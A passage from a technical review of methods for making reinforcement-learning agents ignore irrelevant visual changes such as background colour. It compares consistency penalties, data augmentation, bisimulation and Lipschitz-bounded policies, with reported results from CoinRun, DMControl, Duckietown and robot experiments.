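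Adding the penalty hardly changed the features either. Lee and colleagues had people play the level on different backgrounds and recorded the images. For each image from the familiar background, they found the image from an unfamiliar one with the closest features, then went back from that image to its closest match on the familiar background. If this led back to within one step of the starting point, they counted the two recordings as well aligned there. This happened for 18.9% of images with ordinary PPO, 64.7% with random convolutions and 67.8% with the penalty as well. The penalty is meant to align features, but the gain from adding it was smaller than the spread between runs.

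One likely reason is that the penalty was largely redundant. An agent trained on perturbed images loses reward whenever a colour change makes it act wrongly, so PPO's ordinary loss already discourages such reactions. The penalty's weight could also have been too small, since the choice of weight mattered a great deal in car racing.

Slaoui and colleagues' agents were in the opposite position, because only the penalty used the recoloured images. Put side by side, the two studies cover different parts of the same experiment:

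| Images used for reward | Penalty | Car racing, score on all colours | CoinRun, success on unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | No | 60 | 34.6% |
| Original only | Yes | 553 | not tested |
| Altered | No | −35 | 76.7% |
| Altered | Yes | not tested | 78.1% |

The results are compatible because the penalty made a large difference to agents that otherwise saw only one background, and little or none to agents that already learned well from altered images. The CoinRun test that was not run would show how much of the gain from 34.6% to 76.7% the penalty could achieve by itself. The missing car-racing test would show whether the penalty could help an agent succeed when it fails under domain randomization.

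In CoinRun, PPO learned from images whose colours changed at random throughout training, with only a tenth left clean. Random colours therefore don't always stop PPO from learning, even though the randomized driver failed. The two experiments differ in the game, the network and the kind of alteration, and it is unclear which of these explains the different outcomes.

### Reuse on small robot cars

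Slaoui and colleagues released their code. In the thesis *Domain Randomization for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Self-Driving Environments*, Béres (2021) later applied the same kind of penalty to Duckietown, a model town with small robot cars that steer by camera. Béres first trained the image-processing network separately, on 200,000 simulated scenes, then trained an agent to drive using that network's output. The thesis did not attempt to repeat the original experiments.

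Béres built two versions of the image network. One learned to estimate the car's angle and distance from the lane and how sharply the lane curved. The other was an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Béres trained each version on the simulator's original images, on randomized images, or on original images with a penalty for giving different outputs on the randomized version of the same scene. The penalty always had a weight of 1.

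The first two columns of results show the percentage of the task that the cars completed in simulation. The last column shows how many times per minute someone had to put the real car back on the track, for the outer and inner lanes. These rates are calculated from the average survival times.

| Image network | Original look | Randomized look | Resets on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane estimates, original images | 88.6% | 12.5% | could not drive |
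| Lane estimates, randomized images | 39.2% | 79.9% | 6 and 3 |
| Lane estimates, penalty | 90.8% | 84.0% | 1 and 2 |
| Autoencoder, original images | 54.4% | 18.2% | 12 and 13 |
| Autoencoder, randomized images | 52.9% | 82.7% | 2 and 0 |
| Autoencoder, penalty | 83.4% | 82.3% | 0 and 0 |

In simulation with randomized visuals, the penalty did about as well as training directly on randomized images. It did better mainly on the simulator's original visuals, where direct randomization did badly. Béres suggests that the randomization was too extreme, since the randomized images were usually much darker than the originals. The networks trained with the penalty had seen both kinds of image, so part of their advantage may come from training on the originals.

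On the real track, the cars needed fewer resets with the penalty than with direct randomization. Béres and Gyires-Tóth (2023), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Randomization with Real Images for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, got the best results by also training the autoencoder on real camera images. They concluded that penalty-based methods "seemed to outperform direct methods" when no real images were available.

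The cautious wording is justified, because Béres also swapped the driving agents between two of the lane-estimating networks in the thesis, and both new pairs drove better than either original pair. With its own driving agent, the network trained on randomized images needed six resets on the outer lane and three on the inner. With the agent from the penalty experiment, it needed none on the outer lane and one on the inner, and the opposite combination gave the same result. A difference of a few resets per minute may therefore come from the driving agent or from chance, rather than from how well the image network ignores irrelevant changes.

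## How does the penalty compare with later methods on harder visual changes?

The cart-pole and car-racing tests changed only the colour of a plain background. Other researchers have tested agents with moving videos, new camera angles and different lighting. None of the comparisons below includes the original feature penalty, but several of the methods compared also train on two images of the same state. One of these, SODA, closely resembles the penalty.

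### Three harder tests

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Its simulated bodies walk, spin an object or swing up a pole, and a perfect episode scores 1,000. Agents train in one fixed scene and are then tested on four kinds of visual change. Two recolour the background, floor and body, one mildly and one strongly. The third replaces the distant backdrop with a video. The fourth replaces the floor as well, which also removes shadows that some agents had learned to use.

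In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) varied object colours, camera position and background videos, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They first tested agents trained without distractions. The best agents lost half their score at a colour setting of 0.6 or a camera setting of 0.2. They also lost half when an unfamiliar picture made up less than a tenth of the blended background. Colour was therefore the easiest of the three changes, and it is the only one that Slaoui and colleagues tested.

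The distractions also lowered scores more in combination than their separate effects would predict. One agent kept 81% of its normal score with mild camera changes, 101% with mild colour changes and 41% with a few background videos. If these effects multiplied, it would have kept about 33% with all three, but it kept only 21%. At the next level of difficulty, with everything moving, agents barely beat a version whose camera faced away from the scene. A penalty that works for each change alone may therefore fail when they occur together.

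*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to driving, indoor navigation, robot arms and robot hands. It varied the appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout and robot body. The last two are relevant to the task, because a narrower road or a different arm can change which action is right or what an action does. All eight algorithms compared did poorly on both, and an invariance penalty would be the wrong remedy for either.

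### Penalties on the policy and the value estimate

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), which adds two output penalties to PPO. One compares the action probabilities for a plain and an altered image, much like the penalty of Aractingi and colleagues. The other compares V(s) and V(φ(s)), the network's estimates of the return for the two images. *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes them as:

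G_π = D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|φ(s))) and G_V = (V(s) − V(φ(s)))²

In Raileanu and colleagues' pseudocode, the program records the network's outputs for the plain image, then trains the network to produce similar outputs for the altered image. The gradient from this training passes through both the head and the feature extractor. PPO's ordinary loss uses only plain images, so the policy never learns from reward on altered ones.

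Swapping altered images into PPO's training data after the agent has acted on the originals makes the updates wrong. PPO learns from actions that a slightly older policy chose, and weights each one by the new policy's probability for it divided by the old policy's. Suppose the agent pushed right with a probability of 0.9 on a plain image. If training substitutes an altered image on which the same policy gives "right" only 0.3, the ratio is 0.33 when it should be 1, because the policy has not changed. Lee and colleagues avoided this because their agent also acted on the perturbed images, so both probabilities came from the same kind of input.

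Raileanu and colleagues tested how much the penalties add to training on altered images by comparing DrAC with RAD, which trains on altered images without a penalty. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, and chose the best alteration for each game. With ordinary PPO set at 100, DrAC averaged 138 on new levels and RAD 131, with standard deviations of about 10. The policy penalty alone scored 127 and the value penalty alone 115. On average, the penalties added little to a well-chosen alteration.

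DrAC's advantage over RAD was much larger when the alteration suited the game poorly. With greyscale images and random convolutions, RAD fell well below ordinary PPO on three of the games, while DrAC matched or beat PPO. The method of Lee and colleagues averaged only 78 across all 16 games. But new Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, and cropping was the best alteration for half the games, so Procgen is a poor test of whether an agent ignores colour.

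Raileanu and colleagues also measured how much the action probabilities shifted when only the background changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, which was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that chooses its alterations automatically. Training on altered images alone, as RAD does, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over PPO.

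### Predicting the plain image's features

Soft data augmentation (SODA), the method of Hansen and Wang, divides the work in the same way as the original feature penalty. The agent learns from reward on plain images, and the altered images only train the features. The reward loss comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that learns action values along with a policy. The consistency loss works as follows:

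1. The feature extractor processes an altered image. One small network compresses the resulting 14,112 features to 100 numbers, and a second one, the predictor, transforms them again.
2. Slowly changing copies of the extractor and the compressing network process the plain image, giving another 100 numbers.
3. The program scales both lists to length 1. The loss is the squared distance between them.
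4. The gradient changes the extractor, the compressing network and the predictor through the altered image only.
5. The slow copies move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

Scaling to length 1 removes one weakness of the original penalty, because the network can no longer reduce the loss by shrinking its features. But the policy uses the full set of features, while the SODA loss compares only the 100 numbers they are compressed into. Two images can give the same 100 numbers and still differ in features that affect the action. A small SODA loss therefore doesn't limit how much the policy changes, even when the weights of the head are known.

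Hansen and Wang used the same alterations with and without the consistency loss, which makes their results especially useful here. They tried random convolutions and a random overlay, which blends the observation equally with an unrelated photograph. The averages over five tasks with a video as the backdrop were:

| Images used for reward | Consistency loss | Random convolution | Random overlay |
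|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 521 | 521 |
| Plain | Yes | 583 | 810 |
| Altered | No | 277 | 743 |

The first row shows the same agent in both columns because it trained with neither alteration. Adding the consistency loss raised the agent's score by 289 points with overlays but only 62 with convolutions. The agent trained with overlays and no consistency loss beat SODA with convolutions, so the choice of alteration mattered more than how the agent used it. A convolution treats every part of an image the same way, whereas an overlay adds new local colours and textures, as a video does.

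The difference between the last two rows is harder to interpret, because SODA both adds the consistency loss and removes altered images from the reward loss. On two tasks with a walking figure, Hansen and Wang tested an agent that kept altered images in the reward loss and added the consistency loss. During training, it did considerably better than an agent that only learned from altered images, but worse than SODA. In CoinRun, by contrast, adding a penalty to an agent that already trained on altered images had made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that PPO learned well from convolved images in CoinRun, while SAC often failed to learn from them here.

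### One target for both images

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, found that altered images can destabilise the targets in deep Q-learning. Suppose the reward is 1 and the next observation is worth 60 on a plain image, but the network gives it only 50 on a green one. With γ = 0.99, the target is 60.4 or 50.5 depending on an irrelevant colour. Their method, SVEA, always computes the target q from the plain next image, as Slaoui and colleagues had done. It then trains the values of both current images towards that target:

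L = ½(Q(s, a) − q)² + ½(Q(φ(s), a) − q)²

The loss contains no explicit penalty, but we can rewrite it as:

L = (Q̄ − q)² + ¼(Q(s, a) − Q(φ(s), a))²

Here Q̄ is the average of the two values. If the values are 59.4 and 55.4 and the target is 60.4, the original form gives 0.5 + 12.5 = 13. The second form also gives 13, with 9 from the error of the average and 4 from the difference between the two images' values. SVEA is therefore ordinary Q-learning on the average value plus an output penalty with a fixed weight, applied to the action the agent took. The penalty and the reward loss share a scale, so there is no λ to tune.

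The gradient reaches the feature extractor and the value head through both images. SVEA trains the policy only on plain images, and the policy's loss does not change the extractor. The policy becomes less sensitive to altered images only because it uses the extractor trained by the value loss.

With random convolutions, the walking figure scored 760 in strongly changed colours. The score dropped to 605 when the targets also came from altered images, and to 569 when the value loss used only altered images for the current state. The underlying agent, DrQ, sees only small random shifts of the image and scored 520. The standard deviations were between 91 and 148 over five runs, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain. No variant removes only the difference term, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

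Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube to a mark, then changed the camera position, colours, lighting and background together. DrQ succeeded 26% of the time. Adding random convolutions to DrQ lowered this to 12%, because the agent rarely learned the task even in the training scene. SVEA reached 48% with the same convolutions, mainly by allowing the agent to learn from strong alterations at all.

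### Altering only the less sensitive pixels

In *Don't Touch What Matters*, Yuan and colleagues introduced task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA), which chooses which pixels to alter. TLDA perturbs a small area around each pixel and divides the resulting change in the policy, measured by total variation distance, by the change in the image. This gives a local Lipschitz constant for each pixel. TLDA keeps the original values of pixels with above-average constants and alters the rest. The value loss then pulls the value estimates for the original and altered images towards the same target, so the gradient follows much the same path as in SVEA. The value loss is the only loss they changed, and they did not specify whether the policy also trains on altered images.

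Their theoretical justification is weak. They bound the difference between the action values of a plain and an altered image by 2 r_max(K·d + 1)/(1 − γ). But two action values can never differ by more than 2 r_max/(1 − γ), and K·d is never negative, so the bound is never smaller than the largest possible difference, even for a policy that ignores the alteration completely.

The experiments give better support. Keeping random patches of the original image instead of the sensitive ones hurt learning on some tasks, so the choice of pixels matters. The next table gives averages over five tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. One task differs from those in the SODA table, so the averages for SODA differ too.

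| Method | Colours, convolution | Colours, overlay | Video, convolution | Video, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 729 | 715 | 556 | 716 |
| SVEA | 753 | 749 | 593 | 736 |
| TLDA | 743 | 764 | 738 | 748 |

DrQ averaged 468 on new colours and 492 on videos. All three methods scored much higher, and they differed little from one another when trained with overlays. Preserving sensitive pixels helped most when agents trained with convolutions and were tested on videos, where the other two methods lost much of their advantage over DrQ. The choice of alteration also explains one of the exceptions that Lyu and colleagues found. With videos behind the standing figure, SVEA scored below DrQ when trained with convolutions, but well above it when trained with overlays, reaching 961.

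The problem was further from solved than these scores suggest. When the video replaced the floor as well as the backdrop, SVEA averaged 468 over the original five tasks, SODA 442 and DrQ 139. In a driving simulator, Yuan and colleagues trained agents in one kind of weather and tested them in four others. TLDA drove 100 metres without a collision in 52% of attempts in the training weather and 8–18% in the new weather. SVEA did so in 49% of attempts in the training weather and 1–9% in the new weather. The new weather also made the road more slippery, which may explain some of the drop.

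### Making the errors equal

Domain Invariant Q-Learning, by Dupuis and colleagues, penalises differences between value losses rather than between features or outputs. The penalty comes from risk extrapolation, a successor to invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a predictor that works equally well in every training environment. At each step, the method takes one clean and one distracted image of the current state, and the same for the next state. Pairing each current image with each next image gives four value losses. The total loss is their sum plus β times their variance. The gradient passes through both current images, and the policy also trains on both.

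Two images can have equal losses but different values. If the target is 60.4, a value of 59.4 on the clean image and 61.4 on the distracted one both give a loss of 1. The variance of the losses is then zero, although the values differ by 2. Dupuis and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that equalising the losses makes the values invariant by definition. The values also have to be accurate, which is the purpose of the other terms.

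On the Distracting Control Suite, averaging the losses over clean and distracted images was no better than ordinary SAC trained on distracted images. The full method scored roughly 30% higher than these baselines. Part of this gain may come from pairing clean and distracted images across time steps. The averaging agent lacked both this pairing and the variance penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The penalty also had a drawback, since the full method did worse than averaging in the clean environment.

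The range of distractions in training still limited what the agents could handle. Agents trained without camera movement lost more than half their score when the camera moved. Agents trained at medium intensity lost about 30% at the hardest level, but they scored lower overall than agents trained on easier images.

### Grouping states by reward and dynamics

All these methods need someone to choose the alterations. Bisimulation avoids this by defining two observations as equivalent when every action leads to the same rewards and to equivalent next states. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

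d(s, u) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(u, a)| + γ·W(P(·|s, a), P(·|u, a)) ]

P(·|s, a) is the probability distribution of the next observation. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A pole on a white background and the same pole on a green background get the same rewards and move in the same way, so the distance d between the two observations is 0. If two observations have different best possible returns, d is at least as large as that difference, so the metric separates states that the agent needs to distinguish.

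Norm Ferns and colleagues developed such metrics for continuous problems in 2011, and Amy Zhang and colleagues used them to train image features in 2020. The training loss makes the distance between the features of two observations match an estimate of d. The observations can come from different moments, so the method doesn't need two images of the same state, which is an advantage with a real camera.

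With bisimulation, the agent still has to see the nuisance vary. If every training image has a white background, no pair of observations can show that a green background would be equivalent, and the toy network with w = 5 and b = −3 could satisfy the loss perfectly. Bisimulation is therefore better suited to teaching an agent to ignore distractions it sees in training than to preparing it for new ones.

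Rare rewards cause another difficulty. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward it has seen is 0, so a network can match all the estimated distances by giving every observation the same features. The feature penalty has the same trivial solution, but it can at least train the network to ignore the background before the agent earns any reward.

Hansen and colleagues called the early results with distractions encouraging. They added that the best extra training task depends on the control problem, and that a poorly chosen one can interfere with learning from reward. Neither their comparison nor the one in RL-ViGen includes a bisimulation method, so it is unclear how such methods rank against SODA or SVEA on the same tests.

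### Pretrained image networks

Another approach starts with an image network already trained on images with many backgrounds. PIE-G, for example, uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In RL-ViGen, Yuan and colleagues found that PIE-G did best at indoor navigation when the rooms' appearance and lighting changed, and that it adapted well when a robot hand had to handle objects in new surroundings.

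It was less successful in driving at night. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its training photographs, which mostly contain more fine detail than dark scenes do. The best driving agent was trained on images with some coarse or fine detail removed. Nearly every method failed under large camera changes except SGQN, which learns to identify the pixels that matter for a decision. But SGQN did badly in first-person navigation and driving. No method was best across all the tests, so a high score on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark does not reliably predict performance on other tasks.

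DrQ appeared to generalize somewhat in the driving test, but probably only because it ignored the image. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it chose from the same distribution of actions whatever the image showed, which would make it perfectly invariant, like the coin-tossing cart-pole agent.

A more powerful network still needs suitable training to cope with visual changes. Hansen and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, and trained it from scratch. Trained with DrQ, the walking figure scored 920 in the training scene and 94 in new colours. Trained with SVEA and random convolutions, it scored 918 and 877.

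Ai, Wu and Hsu (2023), in *Invariance is Key to Generalization*, used pretrained networks more restrictively. Their navigation policy never receives the camera image. One pretrained network estimates the distance to each point, and another labels objects. The program reduces these labels to broad categories such as free space and obstacle, so a tree and a wall both become obstacles. The team trained the policy by imitation in simulated houses, then tested it on a four-legged robot in a laboratory, a corridor, a pavement and a grassy area.

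The robot reached its goal in 80–100% of trials in each real location, compared with 0–40% for a policy that used raw images. All the real-world rates are multiples of 20%, so there were probably only five trials per location. When the policy used distance without the object categories, success on the pavement fell from 100% to 20%. A policy with four other kinds of pretrained features averaged only 30% in the real locations, so the kind of features matters as much as the pretraining.

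This design achieves some of the feature penalty's aims without a penalty. If the two networks produce the same distances and labels in any lighting, the policy has to give the same action probabilities. But the designer must know in advance which information the task needs.

Explicit training for invariance can still help in navigation. *ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent with a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment changes. It combined contrastive learning, which makes the features of related images similar and those of unrelated images different, with an extra task such as predicting depth from images whose style had been changed. Contrastive learning failed when added to the world model on its own, but worked with the extra task. The agent outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods in unfamiliar simulated homes, and beat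 recent navigation systems built on large language-guided models.

### Consistency training in 2025 and 2026

Consistency penalties are still used, mostly on outputs. For example, *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) uses a KL penalty when fine-tuning vision-language-action models with PPO. Raileanu and colleagues identified a problem with putting altered images into PPO's probability ratios. A penalty is a natural choice here because it lets the model learn from those images while keeping them out of the ratios.

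The other recent robot results in this field rely mainly on varied training images. The door-opening humanoid of Xue and colleagues and the walking humanoid in *VLK* both succeeded far more often after training with randomized visuals. These experiments compared different kinds and amounts of randomization, but did not test the same randomization with and without a consistency penalty. They show that agents can become robust without the penalty, but not whether adding it would make them more robust or reduce the training they need.

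A penalty also has no effect on failures caused by changes the robot should respond to. In Jin and colleagues' bell-pressing trials, varying the table height during training helped more than varying the background.

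## Why not make the policy smooth in every direction?

A policy that reacts only weakly to any change in its input also reacts weakly to a change of background. Several groups have tried to build such policies by limiting how strongly the network responds to every possible change. Their methods don't require a second rendering of the state or a prior decision about which changes are irrelevant. The feature penalty requires both because it acts only along the changes in its randomization range, but the policy can still react sharply to everything else.

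### A background covers more pixels than a pole

Cart-pole images show why this freedom matters. One colour frame contains 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers between 0 and 1. If a change in brightness shifts every number by 0.5, the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is 0.5 × √21,168, or about 73. Now suppose a thin black pole tilts in front of a white background and 60 pixels change, half from black to white and half from white to black. Then 180 numbers change by 1 each, and the distance is √180, or about 13.

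Under a uniform Lipschitz bound, the most the policy's output can change is proportional to the distance between two inputs. If the bound limits the response to a change of background to ε, it limits the response to the pole tilting to about 0.18ε. Proposition 1 gave a useful guarantee only when the action probabilities changed by less than 0.01 between backgrounds. A uniform bound strict enough to ensure this would let the tilting pole change the probability of pushing right by less than 0.002, so the agent could not balance the pole.

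Conversely, an agent that raises the probability of "right" from 0.1 to 0.9 when the pole tilts needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.8/13.4, or about 0.06. With that constant, the background could change the probabilities by up to 4.3. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, this bound doesn't limit the background's effect.

Measuring distance differently does not solve the problem. If the distance is the largest change in any single number, the background change has size 0.5 and the pole change has size 1. The bound then allows twice as much response to the pole as to the background, but the agent needs roughly a hundred times as much. The Lipschitz constant over randomizations, K, avoids this conflict because it compares only renderings of the same state.

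### Networks with a built-in bound

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested networks that satisfy a Lipschitz bound whatever weights they learn. Their building block is a layer that never increases the distance between two inputs, so a chain of these layers scaled by a fixed factor L has a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

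The type of layer strongly affects how smooth the network becomes. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value (spectral normalization) usually shrinks the input in most directions, so after several layers the network can be much smoother than the bound requires. Cayley layers keep every singular value at exactly 1. Sandwich layers are more flexible because they allow a weight matrix to stretch its input, as long as the whole layer, including its nonlinear function, does not.

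Barbara and colleagues trained networks of each type to play the video game *Pong* from greyscale images, where a perfect score is 21. They measured how large a disturbance had to be to make the agent lose on average. For the worst-case disturbances, they used the network's gradient to change its output as much as possible for a given Euclidean size.

| Network | Bound L | Undisturbed score | Random noise needed to lose | Worst-case disturbance needed to lose |
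|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | −18.7 | already losing | already losing |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

With L = 10, the Sandwich network scored almost as well as the ordinary network and withstood worst-case disturbances more than ten times as large. Its advantage against random noise was less than twofold. With spectral normalization and L = 20, the agent lost nearly every point, and the largest Lipschitz constant the researchers could find in that network was only about 6.

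The two networks with L = 100 had almost the same measured constant, about 42, yet the Sandwich network withstood a worst-case disturbance twice as large. So smoothness alone doesn't determine robustness. The network with spectral normalization also played worse from the start, so it had a smaller lead to lose.

The team's other task was swinging up a pendulum, with the angle and speed as inputs. The best policy for this task switches direction abruptly. A bound of 4 lowered the reward only from −153 to −157, and the constrained agent still worked with a 0.1-second delay that made the unconstrained agent fail. Tightening the bound to 3 hurt performance.

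Neither test changed the scenery. On cart-pole images like those above, a bound of 10 would allow the network's scores to change by about 730 when the background shifts by 0.5. A change of 5 in the difference between two scores can lower an action's probability from 0.92 to 0.08.

### Bounds for cloned policies and value estimates

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a Lipschitz bound to behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that uses no rewards. Each layer of the network has its own trainable limit, and the program rescales the layer's weights so that the largest row sum of their absolute values equals that limit. The product of these limits bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, and an extra loss term penalises the product only when it exceeds a chosen L.

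They then disturbed the agents' observations with random noise and several trained adversaries, and recorded the lowest average return. For a simulated humanoid, setting the limit L to 5 raised the lowest return from 2,348 to 3,548 and barely changed the undisturbed return (5,399 without the limit, 5,313 with it). A one-legged hopper gained much less, from 889 to 1,094, with standard deviations of about 500. Agents copied the expert poorly when L was too small and behaved like ordinary agents when it was too large.

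*Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024) smooths the action values instead of the policy. For each saved step, it uses the gradient to find a nearby state ŝ with a lower estimated value, then adds λ(Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))² to the loss. This has the same form as an output penalty, with ŝ in place of a second rendering.

The justification for the penalty is a proof that the best worst-case values have a Lipschitz constant of at most L_R/(1 − γL_T), where L_R and L_T are the largest rates at which the reward and the next state change with the current state and action. The proof requires γL_T to be below 1, so with γ = 0.99 the difference between two states can grow by only about 1% per step. The difference between the states of two falling poles can easily grow faster than that.

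Chen and colleagues tested each agent with 121 combinations of mass and friction. They scored each combination 1 if their method did significantly better than ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC), −1 if it did significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.82 for a two-legged walker and 0.63 for the hopper, but close to 0 for two other bodies. Training updates took about one and a half times as long. Because these tests changed the dynamics, we can't infer from them how a smoother value estimate would handle a green background.

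### Smoothing a robot's actions

Robotics researchers mostly want smooth policies for a different reason. Trained policies often make motors jitter, which wastes energy and wears out the hardware. Researchers usually reduce the jitter by penalising differences between the actions a policy takes in similar states. Their methods vary mainly in which states count as similar.

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared slopes of every action with respect to every input. This penalty covers all directions, but it made each round of PPO about 1.5 times slower with an ordinary network. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* is more selective and counts two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state.

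In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) restricted the penalty further, to the squared difference between the action in one state and the action in the state that actually came next. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, their method reduced a measure of rapid oscillation by 63.2% on average.

Their comparisons are good evidence that smoothing the policy in every direction lowers its return. With moderate smoothing, the methods earned similar returns. With strong smoothing, penalising only actual steps preserved much more of the return than penalising every direction. On the hopper trained with PPO, their agent and one with a penalty on all slopes were about equally sensitive to sensor noise, but their agent's return was 3,002, compared with 1,878 for the other and 2,658 for the ordinary agent.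 In two simpler tasks, they added random noise to the next state so that the penalty covered a wider range of directions. This made the policy less sensitive but also lowered its return.

The feature penalty is also selective, and the directions it smooths conflict even less with the task. Consecutive states sometimes need different actions, for example when the pole passes through upright, whereas two renderings of the same state never do. But smoothing over time can't replace the feature penalty. Ahn and colleagues proved that smoothing over time also makes actions similar in different states that lead to the same next state. If the background keeps its colour throughout an episode, a state shown on white and the same state shown on green never lead to the same next image, so smoothing over time doesn't make their actions similar.

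The feature penalty might work better if its weight increased gradually during training. Ahn and colleagues raised the weight of their smoothness penalty gradually from zero, so the agent could learn to earn reward before its policy had to be smooth. For a four-legged body trained with SAC, this gave a return of 4,251, compared with 3,656 without the penalty and 2,572 with the penalty at full weight from the start.

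The other detail is the gap between an average penalty and the worst-case constant K. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) penalises policy differences within a small region around each state, but replaces the mean over a batch with T·log Σ exp(ℓᵢ/T), where ℓᵢ is the penalty for example i and T is the batch mean. If four examples have penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 4, an ordinary mean gives each a quarter of the weight in the gradient, whereas this formula gives about 95% to the last one. Of the paper's three changes to an earlier method, this one and a new measure of policy difference mattered more than the third.

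Stronger smoothing still made the simulated four-legged body slower. But on a real four-legged robot, Kobayashi and Yamanaka's method reduced joint speeds and energy use without making the robot significantly worse at following speed commands. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell over with the ordinary policy but not with the smoothed one.

### Small changes chosen by an adversary

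An adversary looks for the small change in the image that does the most damage. Lee and colleagues hoped that training on random perturbations would also protect against such changes. To test this, they used the policy's gradient to alter every pixel by 0.01 so that the agent's preferred action became less likely. They tested the agents only in the environments they were trained in.

| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, attacked | Lee and colleagues' method, clean | Lee and colleagues' method, attacked |
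|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, one level | 100% | 61.5% | 100% | 88.0% |
| CoinRun, 500 levels | 96.2% | 77.4% | 99.6% | 84.4% |
| DeepMind Lab, score | 352.5 | 163.5 | 368.0 | 184.0 |

Lee and colleagues' method helped substantially on the single level but made little difference in the maze, where their agent still lost half its score, compared with 54% for PPO. The method combines random convolutions with the feature penalty, and they did not test the penalty alone against attacks. The convolutions may account for most of the improvement, as they did on unfamiliar backgrounds.

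The attack was also weak because it computed the gradient only once per image. An adversary that recomputes the gradient to refine the change can usually do more damage. If the agent was averaging its policy over ten randomly perturbed copies of each image, a single gradient may have been a poor guide for the attack, which would make the agent look more robust than it is.

An agent that is robust to randomly sampled changes may still be vulnerable to changes that an adversary chooses. Suppose a linear network's score for "right" is a weighted sum of the 21,168 numbers in the image, and in each colour channel half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. Adding the same amount to every number in a channel leaves the score unchanged because the weights cancel, so a penalty computed from such shifts is zero. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.01 typically moves the score by about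 0.015. But an adversary who picks the harmful direction for each number can lower the score by 21,168 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.1. If the other action's score stays fixed, this reduces the probability of "right" from 0.90 to 0.52.

The same network shows that a uniform bound can be accurate for an attack but useless for a background change. The network's Lipschitz constant is 0.01 × √21,168, or about 1.46, and the attack also has a length of about 1.46. The bound therefore allows the output to change by 2.1, which is exactly what the adversary achieves. For a brightness shift of 0.5 in every input number, the bound allows a change of 106, although the true change is zero.

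Training against an adversary narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the agent trains only on the attacks found during its own training. Wu and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to give similar actions for the worst nearby states it can find. Against newly trained adversaries, these agents' lowest returns were 2,430 for the humanoid and 873 for the hopper, about the same as with ordinary cloning.

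### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that covers every change up to a stated size, including changes that no known attack would find, so testing alone can't provide one. A Lipschitz bound certifies the network's output because it holds for any image and any adversary.

Turning this into a guarantee about reward is much harder. For stochastic policies, Wu and colleagues prove a version of the looser bound in Proposition 1, which is half as large because their rewards are never negative. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the loss of return is at most 10,000 times the largest change in the action probabilities.

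Their cart-pole agent, which has two actions and a limit of L = 10, illustrates the difficulty. It was tested with disturbances of size ε up to 0.10. For two actions, their formula allows the total variation distance to reach 2Lε, which is 2 here and so no restriction. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100, ε would have to be 0.00005 or less, 2,000 times smaller than the largest disturbances in the test. The agent survived attacks better than an ordinary one, with a lowest return of 207 against 186, but the certificate does not account for the difference.

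Another approach is to certify the return directly. Wu and colleagues describe 2021 work by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who added random noise to the observations and proved that the average total reward stays above a certain level for any disturbance of limited Euclidean length. This avoids compounding worst cases at every step. But the proof still limits how far the image can change, and a new background changes it much more than a typical attack does.

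For backgrounds, certifying the policy over the three numbers that set the colour would be more useful than certifying it over 21,168 pixel values. Multiplying the network's constant by the renderer's would give a bound as loose as before, because a small change in colour alters every background pixel. A tighter bound would require analysing the renderer and the network together to show that the effects of these pixel changes cancel.

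### Do adversarially robust policies withstand natural changes?

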